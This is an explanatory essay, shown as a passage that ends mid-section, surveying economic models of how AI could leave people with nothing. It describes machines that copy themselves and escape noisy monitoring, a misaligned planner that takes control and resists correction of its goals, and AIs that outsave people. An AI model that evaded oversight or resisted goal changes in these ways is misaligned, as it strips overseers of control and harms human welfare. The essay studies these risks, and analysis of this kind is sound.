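Good intentions among AI agents might not do much to limit demand for resources. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons, promise their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. The robots outperform people at nearly everything, and despite these commitments, people become a small minority of consumers in an economy where robots mostly serve other robots.

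Standard statistics might not reveal the problem, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts investment. An economy that builds only machines can therefore have rapid GDP growth. The economist Philip Trammell argues that once general-purpose robots can replicate themselves, GDP could explode without an explosion in prosperity, or the reverse could happen.

### What a shortage would do

Von Neumann's economy expands forever because no input ever runs short. The classical economist David Ricardo recognized this requirement in an 1814 letter, quoted by Kurz and Salvadori, where he wrote that profits would never fall if every addition to capital brought Britain "a piece of fresh fertile land".

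Suppose the two-good economy can never produce more than 1,300 units of energy per period, ten times what it starts with. At a growth factor of 1.3, it reaches that limit in about nine periods. If the limit were a thousand times higher, growth would last only about 26 periods longer. Pueyo expects that even nuclear fusion or solar power from space would eventually reach a limit, because all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat.

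At the limit, the economy needs about 1,540 machines to produce its 1,300 units of energy, and those machines take about 770 units to make. The other 530 units, 41 percent of the total, cannot be used for further growth. Firms competing for the scarce energy source would bid up its rent until the surplus went to the source's owner. A fixed factor can therefore end the growth and still leave people with nothing, as in Korinek's machine-only steady state.

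Scarcity also makes the table above less reassuring for people. Bostrom has suggested that even a tiny share of output would be a fortune in an astronomically rich economy. Pueyo replies that this fails if growth is mostly in online services and machines bid up the price of food, much as Korinek and Stiglitz expect. The 1.1 percent that people receive after 20 periods would then be worth only as much farmland as 1.1 percent of the purchasing power can buy at auction.

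Scarcity could also help some workers. Pueyo notes that human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, whereas machines need minerals that are getting scarcer. If machines became expensive enough, firms might keep people for simple jobs, though probably at subsistence wages.

### Machines that copy themselves a little too often

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) includes a fixed factor from the start. In its model, people own all the electricity and all the firms and can unplug any machine, yet they end up with nothing in the only stable outcome.

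H units of hardware and E units of electricity produce F(H, E) units of output. Firms can turn output into either consumer goods or new hardware, one for one, and hardware lasts one period. The supply of electricity is fixed at 1. After replacing the hardware, people can consume

C = F(H, 1) − H

Ely and Szentes keep F general. For an illustration, let F(H, E) = 4HE/(H + E):

| Machines H | Output | Needed for replacement | Left for people |
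|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one machine, which receives all the electricity and makes one replacement and one unit of consumer goods. (The one machine could stand for a billion.) With three machines, output is 50 percent higher, but each machine receives a third of the electricity and makes only enough to replace itself.

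A machine in this model is a unit of hardware plus software. The software has one setting, h, which is the number of copies the machine makes of itself, with the same software. The machine turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. The efficient machine has h = 1. Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.1. Given the same electricity as the others, each makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of consumer goods. What happens next depends on what buyers know.

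If buyers can read the software, they can pay different prices for different machines. Suppose machines with h above 1 sell for nothing. A firm that runs the faulty machine on one unit of electricity gets 1.1 worthless copies and goods worth 0.9, and the electricity costs 1. It loses 0.1, and no other amount of electricity would make the machine profitable, so the firm switches it off and the fault disappears. This result depends on the prices, even with perfect information. If every type sold for 1, which is also a market equilibrium in the model, the faulty machines would spread because firms would have no reason to switch them off.

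If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines must sell at the same price. At a price of 1, the owner of a faulty machine sells 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of goods, and so earns 2, the same as everyone else. No firm loses money, so no firm has a reason to investigate. The ratio of faulty machines to others grows 10 percent per period. If one machine in a thousand is faulty at the start, and prices do not change, about half are faulty after 73 periods.

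The only stable equilibrium without information is the bottom row of the table. Every machine has software that puts copies first however much output it produces, and each has just enough electricity to make one copy. No variant can spread faster because there is no spare output to make a second. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero. People own all the electricity but earn nothing from it, because no firm can use it to make anything they would buy. In Korinek's model, by contrast, people who own the land always receive rent.

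This is a failure of the first welfare theorem, which holds that competitive markets do not waste resources. The theorem assumes that buyers know what they are buying, though not that anyone is benevolent. The price system usually corrects for a machine that makes the wrong things by making it unprofitable. In this model it can't, because the extra copies look like any other machines and sell for the same price.

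### How good monitoring has to be

Buyers will usually have some information, and Ely and Szentes's main result concerns this case. Before buying a machine, the buyer sees a noisy signal S = h + X, where h is the number of machines its maker produced and X is an error between −a and a. The signal for an efficient machine therefore lies between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers take any machine with a signal in that range to be efficient and pay the normal price. A signal above 1 + a reveals a fault.

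Ely and Szentes then assume the worst for the faulty machines, that people destroy all the copies whenever the signal is above 1 + a. If G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x, a faulty machine multiplies each period by at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

The first term is the number of copies and the second is the chance of escaping detection. Their product is 1 at h = 1. When h rises slightly, the number of copies rises in proportion, but the chance of detection hardly changes, because only the largest errors would push the signal out of range and those are very rare. The product therefore rises above 1, so machines spread if their fault is small enough. This holds for every a above zero, so "even the slightest departure from perfect transparency" destabilizes the efficient outcome. The only stable equilibrium is again the one in which people consume nothing. Hadfield and Koh present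 this as a stark example of prices failing to allocate resources.

The argument depends on large errors being rare. Ely and Szentes assume that errors thin out smoothly, so that the probability of an error near a falls to zero. If all errors between −a and a were equally likely, even a small fault would carry a substantial risk. The table compares the two cases for a = 0.1, using a triangular distribution for errors that thin out:

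| Extra copies | Chance of detection, errors thin out | Growth factor | Chance of detection, errors equally likely | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.00095 | 0.5% | 0.996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 | 5% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 | 25% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 50% | 0.55 |

When errors of all sizes are equally likely, every kind of faulty machine dies out, as long as people scrap the ones they catch. Real measurement errors are probably closer to the first case, since very large errors tend to be less common than small ones.

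Even then, making monitoring signals ten times as precise slows the spread of faults a hundredfold. With a = 0.1, the fastest-spreading fault grows by about 0.5 percent per period and doubles in 140 periods. With a = 0.01, the fastest grows by about 0.005 percent per period and takes nearly 14,000 periods to double. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is unstable, but a society might accept an instability that takes thousands of years to matter.

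Ely and Szentes also prove this result only for faults too rare to affect prices. Buyers in the model start out certain that every machine is efficient, so they attribute a suspicious signal to bad luck whenever that is possible. Buyers who had seen a few faulty machines would presumably become warier and pay less for machines with high signals. Ely and Szentes do not trace the path from a small invasion to zero consumption, so it is unclear whether buyers would notice the faults in time to prevent it.

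People might well be late to notice unlimited growth in demand for resources. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), unverified activity by AI agents uses output that could otherwise go to human consumption or reinvestment. If this activity grows faster than productivity, the economy looks healthy for a while and then collapses. Suppose, for example, that unverified activity starts at 5 percent of output and grows 10 percent a year, while output grows 5 percent. The output left for consumption and reinvestment rises for 50 years, to almost six times its initial level, then falls to zero in about 14 more.

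### Who controls the copying

Faults accumulate in Ely and Szentes's model because each machine loads its own software onto the hardware it makes. If people instead installed the software on every new unit from a master copy they had checked, a faulty machine might still make 1.1 units of hardware, but all of them would be normal, so the fault would end with that machine.

Random inspection could work nearly as well. Suppose inspectors fully examine the software of one machine in a hundred and destroy any that are faulty. They are as likely to find a small fault as a large one, while signals of performance work poorly against small faults. In the case above with a = 0.1, the most successful faulty machines multiply by 1.005 without inspections and by about 0.995 with them, so they die out. But inspectors must be able to tell from the software how a machine will behave, and Ely and Szentes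 doubt that people could do this even with full access to the code.

Researchers disagree about how closely AI development resembles natural selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, say the argument that evolution will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources is not compelling as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Dog breeding, for example, is selection in which people decide which dogs reproduce. However, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* argues that an era of "evolvable AI" is beginning. Ely and Szentes's result applies best to AI that makes its own successors with little human involvement.

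### An economy that stops trading with people

In one model, competition could also leave people with no benefit from AI, even though the machines neither multiply nor use up anything people need. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models people and AIs as agents who pass a fixed stock of money among themselves. Each agent chooses what fraction of its money to spend on its own products and what fraction to spend on each other agent's, then keeps to those fractions forever. It cares only about its average utility in the very long run.

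With two agents, buying from the other must at least double what a dollar provides. Suppose that agent A gets utility a from a dollar spent on its own products and b from a dollar spent on B's. A spends a fraction p of its money on B, and B spends a fraction q on A. In the long run A holds q/(p + q) of all the money, so its utility per period is

V(A) = q[pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q)

If B spends everything on A (q = 1) and A spends everything on B, A ends up with half the money and gets b/2. If A instead spends almost nothing on B, it keeps nearly all the money and gets close to a. A therefore buys from B only if b is at least 2a. If B's products are only 50 percent better, A is better off making its own. Even when both agents could double their utility by trading, an equilibrium without trade also exists, because neither gains by being the only one to buy.

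Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two people, and assume that any buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. The AIs never buy from the people, so a dollar that a person spends on an AI never returns to the people. Someone who spent 10 percent of their money on AIs each round would have 12 percent of their original money left after 20 rounds and almost nothing after 100. So in every equilibrium, the people buy nothing from the AIs, however good the products are, and get no benefit from the AIs.

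This result follows from assuming that the utility from a dollar never changes. In an actual market, people's wages and prices would fall as money drained away from them, until some of what they sold was a bargain for the AIs. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 programs or cook 10 meals, and a person can write one program or cook one meal. The AI gives up ten programs to cook a meal, while the person gives up only one. If the person sells meals for five programs each, both gain, although the AI is better at both jobs. Economists call this comparative advantage. It ensures that trade can benefit both sides, but not that a person can earn enough to live on.

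The model's focus on the very long run also matters. In this model, a person would turn down 50 years of excellent medical care from an AI because the money would eventually run out. Cai and colleagues plan to study a growing money supply and agents who value the present more.

The model also contains no land or energy. People whom the AIs ignore neither gain nor lose from the AIs' existence. If people owned land that the AIs needed, the AIs would have to buy or lease it, and people would have a continuing income to spend on what the AIs sell.

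## What does an AI planner with an open-ended goal leave for people?

Suppose one AI decides how to use everything the economy produces. If its utility depends only on some good that people have no use for, and always rises with more of it, the AI leaves people nothing, however rich the economy becomes. If the AI also gives human consumption a small weight, people may end up with almost everything, or with a share that shrinks toward zero while their living standards rise, depending on how quickly extra units of the AI's own good lose value.

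### A planner in charge of all output

Growiec and Prettner released the first version of their model in 2025 and revised it in April 2026. It starts at the moment when an AI takes over all important economic decisions. By then machines can do all the work, so output Y is proportional to K, the stock of machines and computers. The planner divides output between human consumption C and investment. K then changes each year by

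K̇ = Y − C − δK

where δ is the fraction of K that wears out. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy never becomes a bottleneck, so this economy, unlike Korinek's, has no fixed factor and can grow forever.

An aligned planner, meaning one whose goals match human welfare, maximizes

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C) dt

The integral adds up the utility of human consumption at all future dates, discounting later dates at the rate ρ. If machines earn 30 percent a year after wear, ρ is 3 percent and utility is logarithmic, people consume a tenth of net output. The planner invests the rest, so human consumption grows by 27 percent a year.

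Even an aligned planner has to decide how many people there should be. Suppose it has 100 units to distribute, a person needs 1 unit to survive, and a person who consumes c units has utility log c. A planner that maximizes total utility chooses about 37 people with 2.7 units each, while one that maximizes average utility chooses a single person with all 100. Growiec and Prettner warn that the average-utility planner would want a small population, which it could pursue by means ranging from birth control to killing.

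A misaligned planner has the same problem to solve, except that it wants a different good, C†, such as paperclips:

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C†) dt, with K̇ = Y − C† − δK

Human consumption, C, no longer appears in the problem. Subtracting it from the right-hand side of the second equation again shows why the planner would choose to provide none. A unit of C now uses up resources without adding to the planner's utility. The planner gets more utility by spending that unit on C† today, or by investing it to have more C† later, so it sets C to zero. This holds at any discount rate and any curvature of the utility function, even if utility has a ceiling, as long as it always rises with C†.

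With the same numbers as before, this planner also invests nine tenths of net output, and its economy also grows by 27 percent a year. The only difference is that the remaining tenth goes to paperclips.

A planner that needed people's work might still feed them as a cost of production. Growiec and Prettner expect this need to end, because people keep their jobs only as long as they are cheaper than machines. In Korinek's model, people do well when land is unimportant because they keep their wages. The planner pays no wages, so growth without a fixed factor such as land doesn't help them.

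Growiec and Prettner also calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction people should accept for a chance at the aligned planner, if success would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that risk is 45 percent if θ, the curvature of people's own utility, is 1. It drops to 0.28 percent at θ = 1.5 and to about one in 87,000 at θ = 2. It falls so sharply because human utility has a ceiling when θ is above 1.

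### Needs that the planner does not count

A third planner tries to serve people but measures their consumption too narrowly. People consume C₁ + C₂, and the planner counts only C₁:

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C₁) dt, with K̇ = Y − C₁ − C₂ − δK

C₂ might be fresh water, a nutrient or oxygen. Providing it uses resources and adds nothing to the planner's utility, so the planner provides as little as it can. In the sum C₁ + C₂, the two goods are interchangeable, so losing C₂ would be harmless if people had enough C₁. The deaths in this scenario follow from a further assumption that people cannot live without some C₂.

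The disaster may come late because, as Growiec and Prettner point out, the planner may at first lack the technology to produce C₁ without C₂. Crops, for example, supply both food and oxygen, so people would live well until the planner learned to make food without producing oxygen.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the more general result behind this scenario. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, and human utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. Each attribute k has a lowest possible value, b_k. The AI maximizes a continuous function of only some of the attributes, and this function rises with each attribute it includes. The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value.

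Every omitted attribute must be at its minimum in the world's final state. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that it counts. That would increase the AI's utility, so the state would not be final.

People may not end up worse off than they started, since the attributes the AI counts have improved. A second theorem gives the conditions under which harm is certain. For every level of human utility u, the set of feasible states with U ≥ u must be compact, which roughly means that any large enough change to the world is either infeasible or leaves people worse off than u. This holds, for example, if the benefit of each attribute per unit of resources falls toward zero as the attribute grows, provided that benefits and resource use add up separately across attributes and the resources needed for an extra unit never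 approach zero. Then for every u there is a threshold B such that, if b_k is below B for an omitted attribute k, human utility ends up no higher than u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100, and no amount can fall below zero. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, so the four amounts total 16. An AI that counts only revenue and engagement shifts resources toward them. The total of all four rises to 20, when each amount is 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

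The final loss in this example is modest because a website can operate with no diversity. The lowest possible oxygen level, however, is far below what people can survive.

The designers would do best to stop the AI when the total reaches 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can benefit from an incomplete goal if they keep revising it, each time choosing the attributes where extra resources do the most good. For this to work, the AI must not waste resources, interfere with the revisions or change the world faster than people can respond. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe, but the same goal produces valuable results if people limit the agent's capabilities by the right amount.

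Neither remedy is available in Growiec and Prettner's scenario. They expect an AI takeover to be irreversible and the AI to resist changes to its goals, because with different goals it would do less to achieve its present ones.

This also makes an aligned planner dangerous if it fails to learn. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI whose values become fixed before anyone realizes that economic growth is raising the risk of extinction, for example through pollution or new weapons. Suppose the yearly risk starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points each time consumption is multiplied by about 2.7. By their formula, humanity can expect to survive for about 724 years if consumption grows by 3 percent a year, but about 229 years if it grows by 30 percent.

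The planner's measure of consumption can also be too broad and include something lethal, such as an addictive drug that people had never encountered when the AI's values were set. Or the AI may stop working after people have come to depend on machines they can't operate themselves.

### Why a satiation point is not enough

The misaligned planner leaves people nothing because it gives them no weight and can always use more resources. If the planner can have enough, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof no longer works, because taking resources from an attribute that its utility function omits may not increase its utility.

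Suppose the planner's utility is min(C†, 10) and it has 100 units to distribute. It uses 10 and neither gains nor loses by giving away the other 90, so its utility function doesn't determine whether people receive 90 units, 5 or none. If delivering the goods reduced C† even slightly, the planner would deliver none.

Adding a small term for people makes the planner's utility min(C†, 10) + 0.01 log C. If the planner has 5 units to distribute, people receive only 0.01, because the planner values its own good much more. If it has 100 units, it puts 10 toward its own good and people receive the other 90.

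Developers would have to include a term for concern for humanity in the planner's objective, whether on purpose or by luck. Growiec observes in an online comment that such concern, unlike power-seeking, does not follow from instrumental convergence.

### A small weight on people

Growiec and Prettner's misaligned planner gives people no weight at all. Suppose instead that a planner never reaches satiation but gives people a small weight ω (omega). It values its own good with the constant-curvature function and human consumption logarithmically:

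(C†^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ) + ω log C

The planner first decides how much to invest and then divides the rest between C† and C. An extra unit of its own good is worth C†^(−θ), and an extra unit of human consumption is worth ω/C. If one of these were larger, the planner could gain by moving a unit from one use to the other, so it makes them equal:

C = ω·C†^θ

The human consumption share is therefore

C/(C + C†) = ω·C†^(θ−1) / (1 + ω·C†^(θ−1))

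As the economy grows, this share tends to one if θ is above 1 and to zero if θ is below 1. If θ equals 1, it stays at ω/(1 + ω). The table shows what people receive when ω is 0.01, with their share in brackets:

| Total consumption | θ = 2 | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 (1%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.01 (1%) |
| 100 | 38 (38%) | 0.99 (1%) | 0.1 (0.1%) |
| 10,000 | 9,049 (90%) | 99 (1%) | 1 (0.01%) |
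| 1,000,000 | 990,050 (99%) | 9,901 (1%) | 10 (0.001%) |

All three planners start by spending 1 percent of their budgets on people. At θ = 2, extra paperclips lose value so quickly that the planner eventually spends 99 percent of its budget on people. At θ = 0.5, people's share falls to a thousandth of what it was, but they consume a thousand times as much. Only the planner with θ = 0, which values every paperclip as much as the first, keeps human consumption at 0.01 forever.

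The speed of these changes also depends on θ. People receive more than half of consumption once C†^(θ−1) exceeds 1/ω. At θ = 2, total consumption must reach 200, which takes about 20 years if it starts at 1 and grows by 30 percent a year. At θ = 1.1, it must reach 2 × 10²⁰, which takes about 178 years at the same rate and may be physically impossible. People's share could therefore remain tiny for as long as the economy can grow, even though it tends to one in theory.

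People also have to survive until then. Suppose they need 1 unit in total to stay alive. Total consumption has to reach 11 before the planner provides that much at θ = 2, 101 at θ = 1, and about 10,000 at θ = 0.5. With growth of 30 percent a year, people would wait 9, 18 or 35 years for enough food. The logarithm doesn't prevent this, because it treats starvation as an ordinary low level of consumption. If the planner valued log(C − 1) instead, it would provide the first unit before anything else, even with the same small ω.

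The dividing line at θ = 1 also comes from the logarithm. If the planner values human consumption with curvature η (eta), it sets C^η = ω·C†^θ, and people's share tends to one only if θ is greater than η. If a developer set η to 1.5 to match estimates of people's risk aversion, and the planner valued paperclips logarithmically (θ = 1), people's share would tend to zero, although their consumption would keep rising.

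A small weight on human consumption doesn't help people if the planner's utility is linear. A planner with utility C† + 0.01·C gives people nothing, since every unit is worth a hundred times more to it as paperclips. The logarithmic planner always gives people something because the first small amount of human consumption is worth so much to it.

A planner can also fail people by balancing their needs badly. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is too limited because it covers only planners that ignore some attributes entirely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, therefore study planners that value everything people value but make different tradeoffs. They look at efficient states, in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If people would rate at least one efficient state at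 or below some level, some planner of this kind drives the world there.

Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant run by an AI that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can raise satisfaction by buying better ingredients, but then it can afford fewer meals. Some utility functions that rise with both would still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove only that such planners exist and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

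### Would one AI decide everything?

No single planner runs today's economy, and it is not clear that one ever will. The model doesn't cover whether this will happen, because it begins after the takeover. Growiec and Prettner do not treat a takeover as certain. In one illustration, they give a probability of one half to each of four events: AI that can do all the work arrives, it takes control, its goals are misaligned, and, if its goals are aligned, it later fails to correct them. The chance of catastrophe is then 19 percent, or 38 percent if a takeover is certain once such AI arrives.

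People would probably hand over many decisions to AI voluntarily. A company that lets AI decide can cut costs and win customers, and its competitors may have to follow even if they would rather keep people in charge. People also decide so much more slowly than AI that an economy requiring human decisions would grow much more slowly, which would tempt someone to drop the requirement.

This explains why AI might make most decisions, but not why a single AI would. Growiec and Prettner argue that software, unlike a human brain, can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, so the best AI system could run on all available hardware. Even if several developers built comparable systems at the same time, small differences in ability could grow as the better system gained more computing power and improved itself, until it dominated.

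The argument requires the leader to grow faster than its rivals, not just start ahead. If two AIs of equal size grow by 30 and 25 percent a year, the first is only about seven times as large after 50 years. If both grow by 30 percent, neither gains on the other. A leader could pull away much sooner if each improvement made the next one easier, but it might never pull away if rivals could copy its improvements.

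Growiec and Prettner add that a lasting balance of power between several AIs would also be bad for people's access to resources. This seems right if none of the AIs gives people any weight, since ten such planners would leave people with as little as one would. But if one of the ten were aligned and controlled a tenth of all consumption, people could receive that tenth for as long as the other nine did not take it.

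## If people keep their property, does their share still shrink?

Suppose no AI takes anything by force or fraud. People and AIs both own property, courts protect all of it, and each owner decides only how much to spend and save. People's share of wealth can still fall toward zero, because owners who spend a smaller fraction of their wealth each year come to own most of the total. People can grow much richer while their share falls.

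### Ramsey's Bliss

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, calculated how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that utility has a ceiling, which he called Bliss. A nation with satiable wants reaches Bliss with a finite amount of capital, while one whose utility is bounded but always rising approaches Bliss without ever reaching it. Ramsey dismissed unbounded utility because he thought economic causes alone could never provide more than a finite rate of enjoyment.

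Ramsey considered it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyment, but without discounting, many plans for an endless future can have infinite total utility, which makes them hard to compare. The total shortfall from the ceiling, Bliss, can be finite, so Ramsey minimized that instead. Under the resulting rule, the amount saved multiplied by the value of an extra unit of consumption should equal Bliss minus current utility.

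In Ramsey's illustration, a family reaches Bliss, with a utility of 8, at an income of £5,000 a year. If it earns £500, it should spend £200 and save £300. Spending £200 gives it a utility of 3, which is 5 short of Bliss, and an extra pound of spending adds about 1/60. The amount saved times the value of an extra pound then equals the shortfall (300 × 1/60 = 5). Ramsey admitted that this is far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. An agent with a satiation point may therefore be extremely thrifty until it reaches that point.

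At the end of the paper, Ramsey lets families discount the future at different rates. Every family lives forever, can reach Bliss on a finite income and needs some minimum to survive. A family's spending rises as long as the interest rate r is above its discount rate ρ, and falls as long as r is below ρ. Once the economy settles down, the patient families must therefore be at Bliss and the impatient ones at the minimum, or in Ramsey's words, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level."

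Suppose AIs discount the future at 1 percent a year and people at 4 percent. Let the interest rate fall as the economy grows, from 8 percent when total income is 50 to 4 percent at 100 and 1 percent at 400. People need 1 unit to survive and always want more.

| Income at which AIs are satiated | Total income | Interest rate | People receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4% | 90 |
| 300 | 301 | 1.3% | 1 |
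| Never | 400 | 1% | 1 |

AIs that want 10 units stop saving early, and people keep saving until the interest rate falls to 4 percent. AIs that want 300 units keep saving long after that. Once the rate is below 4 percent, people prefer to spend now. They sell what they own and then borrow against their future wages until interest payments take everything above subsistence, which leaves them no better off than if the AIs' wants were unbounded.

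Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of Ramsey's conjecture in which the most patient household ends up with all the capital. Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, showed that this happens within a finite time if households cannot borrow. A ban on borrowing does let the other households keep their wages. If half of all income in the example were wages, people in the bottom row would receive 200 units instead of 1. But if machines did all the work, these people would have no wages to keep, and the ban would not help them.

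In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy where new people keep arriving without any wealth. They find that less patient people can permanently hold some of the capital in this economy, although in some cases the most patient end up with all of it.

### How quickly patient owners pull ahead

The interest rate falls in Ramsey's economy because each additional machine is less useful than the last. In their late 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain this with hammers. A third hammer is worth little to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, interest rates fall and wages rise, which limits inequality. They expect this correction to fail after full automation, because robots that need no human hands stay useful as more are built.

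Suppose the interest rate r never falls. Hayashi notes that households with different discount rates ρ then split into two classes. Those with ρ above r see their wealth shrink toward zero or subsistence, while those with ρ below r see it grow without limit. If r is high enough, the wealth of both people and AIs grows, but not necessarily at the same speed.

As noted earlier, an agent's consumption grows at the rate

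g = (r − ρ)/θ

With a constant r, the agent spends the same fraction m of its wealth every year. Its wealth grows at the rate r − m, and its consumption must grow at the same rate, so

m = r − (r − ρ)/θ

At θ = 1, the agent simply spends the fraction ρ of its wealth. Let r be 10 percent and θ be 1 for everyone. People with ρ = 4 percent spend 4 percent of their wealth each year, and the rest of the return makes it grow by 6 percent. AIs with ρ = 1 percent spend 1 percent, so their wealth grows by 9 percent. If the AIs start with 1 percent of all wealth, and growth compounds continuously, the shares change as follows:

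| Years | Human wealth share | Human consumption share | Human consumption compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99.7% | 1 |
| 100 | 83% | 95% | 400 times |
| 153 | 50% | 80% | 9,800 times |
| 200 | 20% | 50% | 160,000 times |
| 300 | 1.2% | 5% | 66 million times |

After about 153 years, people and AIs own equal amounts, but people still do 80 percent of the consuming because they spend four times as large a fraction of their wealth. Their share of consumption falls to one half almost 50 years later, so a government that watched only consumption would notice the change in ownership late. Any fixed factor of production would end the growth in the last column much sooner, so that growth is not a forecast.

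The timing is sensitive to curvature. If θ is 2 for everyone, wealth grows by 3 percent a year for people and 4.5 percent for AIs, and AIs take 306 years to own as much as people. At that point people account for only 56 percent of consumption, because the two groups' spending rates, 7 and 5.5 percent, are closer together. A difference in curvature can also make AIs' wealth grow faster when both groups are equally patient. If everyone discounts at 4 percent, but θ is 1.5 for people and 1 for AIs, the AIs' wealth grows 2 percentage points faster a year.

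AIs might also earn higher returns on their investments than people do. If they discounted at 4 percent like people but earned 11 percent, they would catch up with people after about 460 years. If they instead discounted at 1 percent, still earning 11 percent, it would take 115 years. Trammell and Patel expect gaps in returns to persist among people, because rich investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to everyone else.

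AIs may not be more patient than people. If they discounted the future at 7 percent, their wealth would grow more slowly than people's, and the AIs' share would drop from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent in a century.

The average person's patience also matters less than that of the most patient people. Suppose that owners as patient as the AIs start with 1 percent of human wealth. Their wealth grows by 9 percent a year, as the AIs' wealth does, so the human share of wealth never falls below about one half. But in the long run, these owners hold nearly all of that half, and every other person's share goes to zero.

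### Why savers do not already own everything

Very patient savers have had centuries to take over the world economy but have not done so. One reason is that the most important productive resource has been people, whom no investor can own. Another is that fortunes pass to heirs with wishes of their own. Human-level AI would let investors build and own workers, which would give them much more control over the future.

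Trammell and Patel add that families have periodically spent their fortunes. They expect owners to guard against this with trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and mention that AI agents may find it much easier than people to commit to a plan. If people live entirely on returns from capital, an heir who wastes a fortune can rarely rebuild it.

According to Trammell and Patel, the people who eventually own most of the wealth will be those who start out richest, save the most, can commit to keep saving, and take the right amount of risk. The right amount is roughly what an agent with logarithmic utility would choose, which investors call the Kelly rule.

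Suppose that every year an investment is equally likely to triple in value or become worthless. An agent with linear utility invests all its wealth, because the expected return is 50 percent, and goes bankrupt the first time the investment fails. An agent with logarithmic utility invests a quarter of its wealth each year. One good year and one bad year multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, so it typically grows by about 6 percent a year. An agent with θ = 2 invests only 12 percent, and its wealth typically grows by 4.5 percent a year. The greediest agent, the one with linear utility, is therefore unlikely to end up the richest if it has risky investments to choose from.

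Even if AIs owned nothing, the same forces would increase inequality among people. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for shares in public companies. After full automation, nearly all income would come from capital. If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich saved a larger fraction or earned higher returns, inequality would keep growing.

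Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep owning the capital. A commenter on their essay disputes this, arguing that AIs will know more than human investors about new forms of capital and that the human share will therefore fall to roughly zero.

Trammell and Patel emphasize a progressive tax on capital as a remedy, which would need strong international coordination because owners can easily move new investment abroad. In the example above, a yearly tax of 3 percent on the AIs' wealth would cancel the advantage they get from patience. Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rate, like the 5 percent a year required of American foundations. If the AIs had to spend 4 percent of their wealth each year, the human share of wealth would stay at 99 percent forever. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, the blogger Zvi objects that such a rule would cause enormous waste and that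 it is unclear what would count as spending.

### Two economies side by side

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also describes an economy in which AIs respect human property and the human share approaches zero. People and AIs accumulate capital in parallel, and ζ, the fraction that AIs own, approaches 1. In the paper's equations, human incomes are the same whether profits go to foreigners or to autonomous AIs.

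Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave preferences unspecified, so their argument depends on technology rather than patience. Human work becomes a negligible part of all the thinking that production requires, and the human economy stays relatively stagnant while the AI economy booms and relies on it less and less.

This is enough to eliminate wages as a share of income, but it does not by itself reduce the human share of wealth. If people can buy shares in the AI economy, earn the same return as the AIs and save the same fraction of it, their share of wealth stays constant even if they never work again. The argument that their share shrinks is strongest if people can invest only in their own economy. If their wealth then grew by 2 percent a year while the AIs' wealth grew by 9 percent, AIs that started with 1 percent of all wealth would own half after 66 years instead of 153. Access to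 investments might therefore affect people's share more than their patience does.

Growiec and colleagues think inequality among people, after an initial rise, may decline again as AIs come to own nearly all the capital. They also warn that two economies on one planet could conflict over energy, land and minerals.

### What satiable AIs do with their surplus

The AIs in these examples always want to consume more. Suppose instead that the AIs together want to consume only 0.05 units a year, and that they own 1 of the 100 units of total wealth. They earn 0.1 units in the first year, so they have 0.05 left over.

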